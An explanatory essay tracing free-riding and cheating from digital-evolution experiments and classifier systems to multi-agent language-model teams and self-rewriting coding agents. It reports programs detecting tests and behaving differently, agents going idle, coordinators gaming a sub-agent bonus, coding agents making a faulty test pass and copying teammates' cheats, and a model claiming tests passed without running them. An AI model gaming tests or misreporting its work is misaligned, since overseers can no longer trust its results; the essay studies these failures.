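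The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they multiplied, the population could solve fewer polynomials. Even with the reward for solving the task, a program that could not copy itself would eventually be overwritten by a self-copier that solved nothing. The number of solved polynomials recovered when a more compact self-copier took over that needed only a few bytes for copying, and programs then evolved that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials. Still, populations solved more of the harder polynomials when Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system than when copying had to evolve.

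The 70 to 100 percent range came from a penalty for the number of steps a program used during the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that reduced this penalty by detecting the test. One of the processor's registers held the test input, which was nonzero in 15 cases out of 16, but the register always held zero when programs ran with a partner. The programs checked the register and stopped early if it was not zero, which saved steps in the test without affecting their ability to copy themselves afterwards. They still had to calculate the polynomial correctly, so this was hardly cheating, but a program that can tell the test from a run with a partner can also behave differently in the two.

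Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University on how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

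Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some tasks sped up a program's reproduction, and programs now evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

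Ofria's filter removed fast mutants that looked fast in the test and kept fast mutants that looked slow, so the second kind accumulated without any program needing to know it was in a test. The final fix worked because it measured programs where they actually reproduced. Ofria co-wrote the survey, so the account is first-hand, but it includes no figures. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions about surprising results, so the collection shows that such results occur but not how often.

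### Can parasites be useful?

Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with self-copying programs of twenty different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, sixteen lengths remained, including the parasite's. This was a single pair of runs, but later work in Avida tested a related idea much more thoroughly.

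*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 populations with parasites to 50 without. A host obtained the resources to reproduce by computing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions provided no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. The hardest function, which tests whether two numbers are equal, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others.

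A host could escape its parasites by switching to a function they did not compute. But parasites evolved that could each compute four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so returning to an easy function gave little protection. Hosts did better if they switched to new, usually harder functions. Without such parasites, hosts might have switched back and forth between two easy functions. The pressure toward harder functions was weaker when Zaman and colleagues kept the mix of parasites fixed or replayed the changing mix from an earlier run, so the full effect depended on parasites evolving in response to the hosts they were infecting.

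In an earlier Avida study, which gave programs extra rewards for the eight easier functions, the hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Populations with parasites came fairly close to that rate without such rewards. However, the harder functions helped the hosts only by protecting them from parasites. Parasites are therefore useful to an experimenter who wants complex programs, but the result does not show that they made their hosts better at obtaining resources.

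*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) gives a more practical example. Hillis was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, but the search kept getting stuck on mediocre ones. He added a second population, made up of lists to sort, and favored the lists that the networks sorted badly. As the networks improved, the tests became harder, which kept the search from getting stuck. Hillis called the lists parasites, but he rewarded them for the useful work of finding faults. Nobody rewarded Tierra's 45-instruction program for such work, and the variety it added to the soup was a side effect of copying itself.

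## Why did rules that shared a reward learn to free-ride?

Programs in Tierra could not charge each other for using their code, but rules do pay one another in *classifier systems*, the learning systems that the computer scientist John Holland developed at the University of Michigan from the 1970s on. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition and an action, and a rule that acts pays the rules that set up its turn. Holland meant these payments to give each rule the credit it deserved, but they did not make clear which rules should receive one important sum.

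### How the bucket brigade pays

A classifier system keeps a list of short messages. Some describe the outside world, and others come from rules that acted a moment earlier. A rule whose condition matches the current messages may change something in the world, post a message, or both. Lane (1992), in *Artificial Worlds and Economics*, gives an everyday example of a rule: if a large vehicle is moving towards you, turn and get out of its path. Each rule has a score, its *strength*, that helps determine which matching rules act and which rules survive when the system replaces weak rules with recombined copies of strong ones.

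The rule that collects a reward often depends on earlier rules that collected nothing. Holland's solution, the *bucket brigade*, appears in his paper in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985). Every matching rule bids a fraction of its strength, and only the highest bidders act. A rule that acts pays its bid to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition. On the next step it may collect bids from rules that its own message activated. When the outside world pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment divide it equally. The strength of a rule that acts therefore changes from *S* to

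$$S' = S - B + P + R$$

where *B* is its bid, *P* the payments it receives from rules it set up, and *R* its share of any outside reward. Holland made bids larger for rules with more specific conditions. The examples below ignore this and set every bid at one tenth of strength.

Suppose rule A earns 100 each time it acts, with no other rule active. Its strength grows until its bid equals its income, which happens at a strength of 1,000. If rule Z always sets up A's turn, Z receives A's bid of 100 and also settles at 1,000. The system needs no record of the whole sequence, because each rule exchanges strength only with its immediate neighbours.

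The drawback is that credit reaches earlier rules slowly. If every rule starts with zero strength, A has 100 after the first reward. On the second run A passes 10 to Z, and on the third Z passes 1 to the rule before it. A rule three steps before A receives nothing until the fourth run, when it gets 0.1.

Holland compared each rule to a middleman who has to sell for at least as much as he paid. The bucket brigade is much closer to a real economy than Eurisko was, since a rule gives up strength to act. But the rules active when a reward arrives split it equally, and the rules whose messages satisfied a buyer split the buyer's bid equally, regardless of what each rule did.

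Holland did consider parasites. Suppose rule C can act only if it receives a message and the world is in a suitable state. An honest supplier changes the world and posts the message, while a parasite only posts the message. When the parasite acts alone, the world is not ready, so C stays inactive and the parasite loses its bid. After enough of these losses, it is too weak to compete. Holland mentions in parentheses "a more interesting case" in which the honest supplier and the parasite are active together, but does not pursue it. In that case C does act, and the equal split gives the parasite half of C's bid.

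### Two rules and one reward

Dividing the outside reward has the same weakness. Suppose a rule B also becomes active when A earns its 100, and B's action cuts the total to 80.

| | A acts alone | A and B act together |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to the system | 100 | 80 |
| A's share | 100 | 40 |
| B's share | none | 40 |
| A's strength once settled | 1,000 | 400 |
| B's strength once settled | none | 400 |

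B gains 40 each time and the system loses 20. If B starts from zero and there is room for both rules to act, its strength rises through 40, 76 and 108, passes 200 at the seventh reward and settles at 400, where its bid equals its share. A and B then have equal strength. A useful rule that earned 30 by itself elsewhere would settle at 300, so the system would be more likely to discard it than B. B also reduces the income of earlier rules that have no dealings with it. If Z supplies A but not B, for example, Z's income falls from 100 to 40.

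More generally, a rule that joins *n* others and reduces a reward of *R* by *d* receives

$$\frac{R-d}{n+1}$$

which is positive as long as the rule leaves any reward at all. Selection does favour milder free riders. A version of B that did no harm would collect 50 and settle at 500. But each rule bears only its own share of the damage it does, so if nine other rules shared the reward, a loss of 20 would cost B just 2.

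In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) call this a tragedy of the commons and trace the argument to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). Many rules in Holland's systems are active at once, so there is "no clear title to reward". Any of them can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse. In Baum and Durdanovic's own program, the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the whole reward.

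Holland's systems have a partial defence against free-riding. Lane notes that every active rule gets a share of the reward whether or not it helped, and that the system separates useful rules from useless ones statistically, over time. If B were active on ten steps for every reward, it would pay ten bids for each share of 40, and its strength would average only 40. If A acted without B half the time, its reward would average 70 and its strength would settle at around 700, so it would outbid B whenever there was room for only one of them.

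B therefore needs a condition that picks out the moments of reward, just as H59 in Eurisko needed to pick out the good conjectures. The system can easily supply one, because A's condition already picks out those moments and the system often uses strong rules like A as parents. Recombining A's condition with another rule's action could produce a rule like B. Some designers also taxed every rule at every step to clear out useless ones, but that mostly hurts idle rules, not active ones like B.

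Holland's own remedy for delay also rewards a rule for being active at the right moment, which is how B gets its share. He suggested a general rule that stays active throughout a plan such as "going home". Because the rule is active when the reward arrives, it gains strength, and the next time the plan begins it passes some of this strength to the rule that started it. The first step of a long plan then gets credit almost at once.

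### Why long chains of rules failed

According to Baum and Durdanovic, a 1989 review by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg found that classifier systems had not managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, identifies two severe weaknesses. The systems had trouble with long chains of rules and with keeping general rules and their exceptions working together.

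Free-riding is one plausible cause, but there are others. In Smith's economic model of the bucket brigade, price changes become very small as they pass down a chain, like the payments of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 in the example above. Baum and Durdanovic add that a chain is stable only if, on average, higher bidders follow the rules in it. A human programmer would naturally give an urgent rule a high bid so that it acts first. But if a low bidder follows, the urgent rule loses money every time it acts and eventually goes broke. The payments would therefore destroy many sensible sets of rules that people can write, even without a free rider.

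The clearest evidence of free-riding in a working classifier system comes from experiments by Rick Riolo that Lane describes. Riolo's system had to find its way through a network of 16 states on four levels, with a reward only on the last level. Random moves scored 150 points per trial on average, and perfect play scored 1,000. At first the system learned the final move and almost nothing else.

Riolo then added a procedure for linking rules. When a rule gained strength just after another had acted, the procedure copied both and joined the copies with a tag. The earlier rule's copy posted the tag, and the later rule's copy required it and so paid for it. But the original of the later rule was still there and needed no tag, so it could use the situation the earlier rule had created without paying for it. The originals had also had time to build up strength and tended to swamp the linked copies.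 Lane calls this free-riding and points out that it eventually hurts the free rider too, because the rules that set up its reward lose strength and stop acting.

With linking alone, the average score reached about 400 after 3,000 trials and hardly improved after that. Riolo then gave a bidding advantage to rules whose conditions matched more of the current messages, which favoured the linked copies, and added a deletion rule that limited the number of unlinked ones. With both changes, the average reached over 600 after 3,000 trials and nearly 800 after 12,000. Also encouraging the system to explore rarely used paths raised it above 900.

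These results show that free-riding was a real obstacle to forming chains, though Riolo's chains had only three moves and the scores don't separate the effects of the bidding and deletion changes. Unlike B, his free riders took useful actions, and they free-rode by not paying their suppliers. The case that harmful rules like B can also free-ride rests mainly on the arithmetic of the equal split.

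### Free-riding with one rule at a time

An obvious fix is to let one rule act at a time and give it the whole reward. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds 1990 simulations that work this way. The strongest matching rule acts alone and passes its bid to the single rule that acted before it. Simulated traders learned to accept a good they never consumed, because they could later exchange it for one they did. Accepting that good brings no reward by itself, so the passed bids must have carried credit back from the later consumption.

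However, a single owner is not always enough. Thomas Westerdale of Birkbeck College showed this in Grefenstette's volume, using a simplified bucket brigade in which one rule acts at each step. Suppose rules can act only in the sequences *hbc*, *dbe* and *dfg*, and only *e* earns a reward, which is 10. Starting with *h* never leads to a reward, but starting with *d* does if *b* comes next.

If the three sequences are equally common, rule *b* receives 10 from *e* half the time and nothing from *c* the other half, so it receives 5 on average and passes back 5. Rule *h* therefore gets 5 every time. Rule *d* gets 5 when *b* follows it and nothing when *f* does, which averages 2.5. The system favors *h* over *d*, although *h* is worth nothing and *d* is worth 5. Even if *f* disappears, so that every sequence starting with *d* earns the full 10, *b* still passes the same amount back to *h* and *d*,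 so the system doesn't favor *d*.

The rules in this example don't share an outside reward, and none of them creates money. Rule *h* can free-ride because rule *b* has only one strength, so it pays the same bid after *d*, when it leads to a reward, as after *h*, when it does not. The payments that sustain *h* therefore come from money that the other sequence earned.

Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, calls such cases "freeloaders" and shows that they arise not only in classifier systems but, with few exceptions, in temporal-difference methods, which estimate the value of a situation partly from the estimated value of the next one. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on these methods because they reduce the noise in estimates. In the bucket brigade, a freeloader's undeserved payoff comes from other sequences that pass through the same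 rule, so the rule's average payment stays correct while its individual payments are wrong. Freeloaders can steadily lower a system's average reward. Westerdale says there are many ways to combat them, but that generally "the freeloaders do not go away". The exception in his analysis is a system with a separate rule for each state of the environment, where the payments converge to the correct values, but no realistic system could hold that many rules.

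### Selecting rules for accuracy

Much of the research on classifier systems has dealt with a different fault, the *over-general* rule, which applies in some situations where its action is right and others where it is wrong. Suppose a rule always turns left and meets two situations equally often. Turning left earns 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, where turning right would earn 200. The left-turning rule averages 500, so it outbids a rule that correctly turns right in the second situation. If the right turn also earned 1,000, the correct rule would win. *Strength or accuracy* calls strong over-general rules a major problem for strength-based systems and traces them to reward functions that, like this one, reward correct actions more in some situations than in others.

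The left-turning rule is not a free rider, because it earned all of its income itself. Its earnings in one situation cover its losses in another, whereas B and *h* depend on income that other rules earned. General rules can also be useful despite their mistakes. Lane's traffic rule needs an exception for people waiting at a bus stop, and when that more specific rule outbids the general one there, the general rule avoids paying for a mistake.

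Wilson's later system, XCS, introduced in 1995, judges a rule by how accurately it predicts payoffs instead of by how much reward it receives. Each rule predicts the payoff that will follow if the system takes the action the rule proposes. XCS copies accurate rules, whether the payoffs they predict are large or small, and uses the predictions separately to choose actions. Every rule that proposed the chosen action adjusts its prediction towards the full payoff, so there is no reward to divide. The left-turning rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, so XCS replaces it with more specific rules that predict 1,000 in one situation and 0 in the other.

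This also removes the commons that B exploited. XCS takes one action at a time, so B's action can't accompany A's. A rule that proposes B's action may survive because it accurately predicts a lower payoff, but XCS will normally choose A's action, which has a higher predicted payoff. A redundant rule that proposes A's action can also survive, but it takes up memory without reducing A's prediction.

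XCS's better performance is weak evidence of how much free-riding had mattered, though. Kovacs, in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, attributes its advantage over strength-based systems to its handling of over-general rules. A system can also get good results without using accuracy. Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux*, used simple equations to show that ZCS, Wilson's earlier system, which selects rules by payoff, can perform optimally if its parameters are set well. ZCS still divides rewards equally, but only among rules that proposed the action the system took. B would get nothing unless it proposed the same action as A, in which case it would do no harm.

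Free-riding in Westerdale's example is harder to fix because it depends on a rule that is too general. Rule *b* has a predicted payoff of 5 but receives either 10 or nothing. Selection for accuracy should replace it with two versions, one that acts after *d* and one that acts after *h*, each with its own price, and *h* would then earn nothing. But if the world looks the same after *h* as after *d*, no version of *b* can be accurate, and *h* keeps receiving payments that *d* earned.

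## Do teams of AI agents free-ride or learn to cheat today?

In Holland's classifier systems, the rules that were active when a reward arrived split it, so a rule could receive part of a reward that other rules had earned. Developers who train teams of neural networks or language-model agents often give every agent the team's whole result as its reward instead. An agent then no longer gains by harming the team, because if it cuts the result from 100 to 80, its own reward also falls by 20. But an agent that does nothing still receives the same reward as one that does all the work.

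### Why a team reward teaches each agent so little

When agents share a team reward, it depends mostly on what the other agents do. Suppose each agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at its own job, and the reward is the number of successes. One agent tries a method that raises its chance to 60 percent. If it works alone, its average reward rises by 0.1, and the reward's standard deviation is about 0.5. In a team of ten, the average also rises by 0.1, but the standard deviation is about 1.6, nearly all of it due to the other nine agents. Detecting the improvement during training therefore takes about ten times as many trials in a team of ten, and about a hundred times as many in a team of a hundred.

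*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, although each agent's update "carries every other agent's luck". In a nine-agent training experiment with a plan fixed in advance, agents learned faster when the reward reflected each one's own contribution. According to the proof, such rewards can help only by reducing noise. Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system selects, however, pushes agents in the wrong direction, because an agent then gains by taking reward from its teammates.

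Noise slows learning, but an agent can stop acting altogether when its exploration lowers the team's reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem and gives the example of a two-player soccer team trained on the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots. The weaker player learns not to shoot, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve. In the paper's maze experiments, one agent stayed idle even when a single network controlled both.

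Another problem for agents that learn separately is that some of their rewards come from teammates' actions they can't see. Sunehag and colleagues expected both problems to get worse in larger teams.

The lazy soccer player is a free rider only in a weak sense. It shares a reward it did not help earn, but it takes nothing from its teammate, and not shooting is the right choice for the team at that moment. The team loses whatever the player might have learned to do.

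### Lazy partners in language-model teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, an existing method for training pairs of language-model agents to solve mathematical problems. A planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. They take turns until they reach an answer, and training gives every turn the same reward, based on whether the answer is right. After training, the reasoner often returned a blank, or copied or summarised the planner's last message, and the planner did almost all the reasoning.

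To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues tested how much each step of the conversation influenced the next. They blocked the model's access to a step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. A misleading step can score as high as a helpful one, because the method measures influence and not usefulness. But a reasoner is clearly not contributing much if removing its messages doesn't change the next step.

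They trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of one half in the short conversation and one quarter in the long one. Other things being equal, training reinforces the short conversation's choices twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies were also shorter, so training favoured them even though the reward didn't depend on length.

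This argument applies only to successful conversations. When both conversations fail, dividing by four leaves a smaller penalty on each turn than dividing by two, so the formula should favour the longer one. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter one is penalised less, but that does not follow from their formula. Their experiments, in which they removed the division and added credit for steps that influenced later ones, provide better evidence. The scores below are for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, averaged over seven sets of mathematical problems.

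| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair trained with the changes | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Training a lazy pair improved its average score, but a single agent trained alone scored higher. With the changes, the reasoner's influence rose during training and the pair outscored the single agent. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies helped much less. It raised the smaller model's score on one set of 500 problems from 74.4 to 75.6, and the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

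Zhang and colleagues also trained the reasoner to discard its earlier replies and start again when they were misleading it, which accounted for part of the improvement. On a hard set of Olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3 with all the changes, 50.6 without the restarts, 47.9 with the division restored and 45.3 without the credit for influence. The two changes aimed at laziness therefore raised the score more than the restarts did, though these are single comparisons on one model.

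The result is also hard to read as one agent exploiting another, because the planner and the reasoner are the same network with different instructions. Training updates one set of weights for both, so the reasoner is not a separate learner that could gain at the planner's expense. Training favoured a division of labour in which one role does nothing.

In Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a "thinker" writes reasoning and a "solver" then gives the answer. In some pairings the solver did better alone than with the thinker's help, yet a shared reward would have reinforced both equally. Compared with a shared reward, rewarding the thinker only for the difference it made raised scores on the same 500 problems by 1 to 2.2 points in four models. Results on other problem sets were mixed. In a team of two, the shared reward seems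 to have hurt performance fairly little.

It is still unknown how common free-riding is across trained teams. Neither study reports the share of conversations in which an agent was lazy. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding among five recurring failures of such teams. It says only that published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two of them.

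Poor teamwork is not enough to show free-riding either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debating language models with human groups, in which each member tends to produce less as the group grows. Its fitted curves put ten debating agents at about 13 percent of their combined potential at most, and groups of ten people at 31 to 79 percent. The paper explicitly does not claim that the agents are loafing. If ten copies of a model make the same mistakes, nine of them add almost nothing, however much work they do.

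### Coordinators that create useless sub-agents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to act as a coordinator that creates sub-agents and gives each one a piece of the task. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a failure called "serial collapse", in which the coordinator does everything itself. The announcement on Kimi's website calls this "a common failure mode".

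Moonshot's remedy was a bonus for creating sub-agents. A bonus like that pays whether or not the sub-agents have anything useful to do, and the report describes the corresponding failure as "spurious parallelism": the coordinator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Kimi Team classes this as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score. The full reward was

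$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where the first term is the bonus for creating sub-agents, the second rewards sub-agents for finishing their assignments, and the third depends on the quality of the final result. The finishing bonus makes it less profitable to create sub-agents that get nowhere. It would still pay for trivial assignments that any sub-agent can finish, which may be one reason why Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training.

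Moonshot also limited the coordinator's time, counting the coordinator's own steps in each stage plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the coordinator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20, the stage counts as 21. Splitting the 20-step assignment into two assignments of ten steps cuts the total to 13. Adding a useless sub-agent that takes five steps leaves it at 21. Useless sub-agents therefore never reduce the total, and they increase it only if they take longer than the slowest useful one.

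These sub-agents were not free riders, because they had no score to raise. Moonshot kept their weights fixed and trained only the coordinator, partly because a right or wrong answer does not show how well each sub-agent did its job. Idle sub-agents were a way for the coordinator to raise its own score.

The report doesn't say how often either failure occurred and gives no examples. Its graphs cover only the successful training, in which accuracy and the number of sub-agents working in parallel rose together. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tested released models as coordinators, gives some reason to doubt that more sub-agents are always better. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. This doesn't show that Kimi's extra sub-agents were useless, because Kimi may have divided the work badly.

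### How cheating spread through Vaid's teams

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixing the plan of each experiment in advance. An agent that worked for several rounds counts once for each round. The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

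Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests it could see and run. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to change or bypass the tests, not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Honest agents either submitted a correct solution despite the failed test or pointed out the mistake. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

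Agents in teams could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most of the experiments, a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. It therefore labelled successful cheats "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In the first round, 33 percent of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated, even though the file was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file without it.

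Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A single example was usually enough to prompt cheating. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

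Vaid then varied what agents saw, one detail at a time. The table gives some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna. In every row except the first, the agent could see a teammate's cheat.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| Remove that sentence | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
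| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Add an honest agent's note to the file | 96% | 93% |
| Add an honest agent's warning to the team chat (cheat unlabelled) | 64% | 21% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that the file labelled as rejected. In a separate experiment, a reviewing agent read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. The rejected code stayed in the file, where the next agent could read how it worked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the code would stop the spread.

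Warnings worked best when they came early. After a warning in the chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the file showed it as accepted. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, compared with 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 percent. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

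This last comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network. If some problems were easier to cheat on, networks working on them would have had more cheaters and more agents next to a cheater, even without copying. The rise from round to round and the effect of the warnings are harder to explain that way.

### Why did the agents copy?

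Vaid favours the explanation that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. People break rules more readily when they see others break them and get away with it, and a language model trained on human writing and human approval might respond similarly. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their choice, and changing the labels changed how many cheated. A test of one small open model's internal state is also consistent with this explanation. On a scale where 0 is the model's state when working alone and 1 is its state when told that cheating is allowed, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so that difference is weak evidence.

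A simpler explanation is that the agents were stuck and a teammate's code showed them how to pass the tests. Every honest solution failed a test, and language models readily reuse solutions they have just read. This probably accounts for much of the effect. With no mention of acceptance, about 6 percent of agents cheated when given an empty file, and 64 percent did when they saw an unlabelled cheat. Adding labels and the sentence about acceptance raised the rate to about 96 percent. These figures come from different experiments, so they only roughly separate the effect of seeing a method from the effect of apparent permission. Agents also copied a cheat 72 times out of 84 when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt, so they don't need a teammate's example to copy one.

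Neither explanation accounts for all the results. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14 percent cheated, although they had no cheat to copy and no sign that anyone would approve of one. In the first experiment, showing single agents a working cheat raised the rate of cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60, and telling them it was a teammate's accepted work made no difference. Who wrote the cheat may matter, since agents copied one written by another agent 48 times out of 84 and one written by the experimenters only 11 times.

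An agent may also fail to copy a cheat because it lacks the skill. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that most of the smaller open models they tested hardly ever copied a teammate's cheat, while several of the strongest commercial models often did. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's behavior in Vaid's study, because the model found and reported the faulty test every time. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so neither study supports a general ranking of the two companies' models.

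### Copying is not the same as being rewarded

In a trained team, reward changes the models' weights, and the changed behaviour continues in later tasks. In Vaid's experiments, every model's weights stayed fixed. An "accepted" label was only something for the next agent to read, and it brought the agent that received it no payment, copies or further training. Earlier training may still have played a part, because a model that developers have rewarded for passing tests might already tend to pass them by any means. The experiments can't show whether it did.

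The results on new tasks suggest that the habit of cheating depended on what the agent could still read. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file for their first problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the file was empty. Among agents whose first file was also empty, 32 percent cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

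Feedback can also change behaviour within a run without changing any weights. According to *PROVE* (2026), agents that reflect on the outcomes of earlier rounds gradually start accepting teammates' work without evidence, because most of that work is correct.

Models can also learn to cheat in training and then pass the cheat on to others that copy it, as happened in experiments by Hu and colleagues. They first trained small coding models against a grader with known weaknesses until the models learned to make failing code appear to pass. Other models without this training then read the resulting code while working on their own tasks, and several adopted the trick. In some chains of agents working on hard tasks, the trick persisted long after the original model had left. Each agent in a chain saw only code that had passed the faulty grader, so the score that had shaped the first models' training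 now determined which code the next agent read. A cheat that passed was as likely to be read as an honest solution. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats when they were plentiful, but when they were scarce, the next agent had little besides cheats to learn from.

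## Do today's self-improving systems cheat as Eurisko's rule did?

Unlike the agents in these teams, Eurisko's rules could rewrite the program they ran on, and since 2025 researchers have built language-model agents that can do the same. Such an agent can raise its score by getting better at its task or by changing what the score measures. When a model grades its own work, training also changes how it grades, so its score can rise without its work improving.

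### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that lets the model edit files and run commands. The agent improves by rewriting this code, while the model stays the same.

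In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own past attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues expected agents that solved more problems to become better at improving themselves. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

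After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems that guided selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. About a third of the measured gain did not carry over. This need not involve cheating, because a system that selects the best of many agents using noisy scores will keep some that were just lucky.

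Much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share, although Polyglot was not used to select it. The best agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of cheating in a separate experiment on a fault in the language model. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

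To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool use. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench problems. For each problem, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it managed that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three problems, with a maximum of 2.

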